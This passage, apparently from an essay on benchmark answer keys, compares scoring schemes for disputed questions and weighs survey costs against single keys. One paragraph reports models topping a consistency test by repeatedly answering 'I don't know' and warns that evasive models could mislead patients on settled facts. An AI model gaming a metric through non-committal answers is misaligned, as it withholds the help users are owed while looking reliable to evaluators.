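| Abstention credit, 5-point penalty | No answer (0) | Key-writers' opinion |
| Share of expert votes | 80 per cent for A | A fairer picture of opinion |
| Average of expert probabilities | 60 per cent for A, if experts judge the evidence well | Opinion, but closer to the evidence |
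| Delayed key with a Brier term | A, with 60 per cent confidence (0.36) | Truth |
| Cultural consensus theory | A, with near certainty | The group's shared answer |
| Surprisingly popular answer | A if experts predict less than 80 per cent for it, B if they predict more | Truth, as far as the group's evidence allows |

Only two of these schemes reward a model for assigning an answer a probability such as 60 per cent. One needs specialists who report their doubts honestly, and the other needs evidence that doesn't exist yet. The surprisingly popular method may pick the better answer, but it doesn't show when the evidence was closely balanced.

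### The case for keeping single keys

Using a single answer key costs much less than surveying specialists. If 20 specialists spent half an hour on each question at $100 an hour, a survey would cost $1,000 per question, or $2.5 million for a benchmark the size of HLE. Most of that money would go to questions whose answers nobody disputes.

They also make results easier to compare. The alternatives require someone to choose a penalty, a panel or a date for revisions, and that choice can reverse a ranking, as it does for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon. Developers would have good reason to argue for whichever choice favoured them.

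The most serious objection to replacing disputed answers in a key is that models can then use "unsettled" or "I don't know" to avoid committing to an answer. Artificial Analysis's AA-Symmetry test checks whether a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded or its options are reordered. Two models from Baseten lead it with scores of 96 and 93, largely because they repeatedly answer "I don't know", which is consistent but of little use to someone who needs an answer. A model trained to avoid commitment could do more harm on settled questions, for example by telling a patient that the cause of AIDS is still under debate.

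These are good reasons to keep single keys for the great majority of questions, but they don't justify giving one to a question that specialists agree is open. Maintainers could move the open questions to a small separate set, along with settled questions that sound equally controversial. Surveying a set of 200 questions would cost about $200,000 at the rate above, which is more than all of GPQA cost but affordable for a developer that trains on tens of thousands of science questions.
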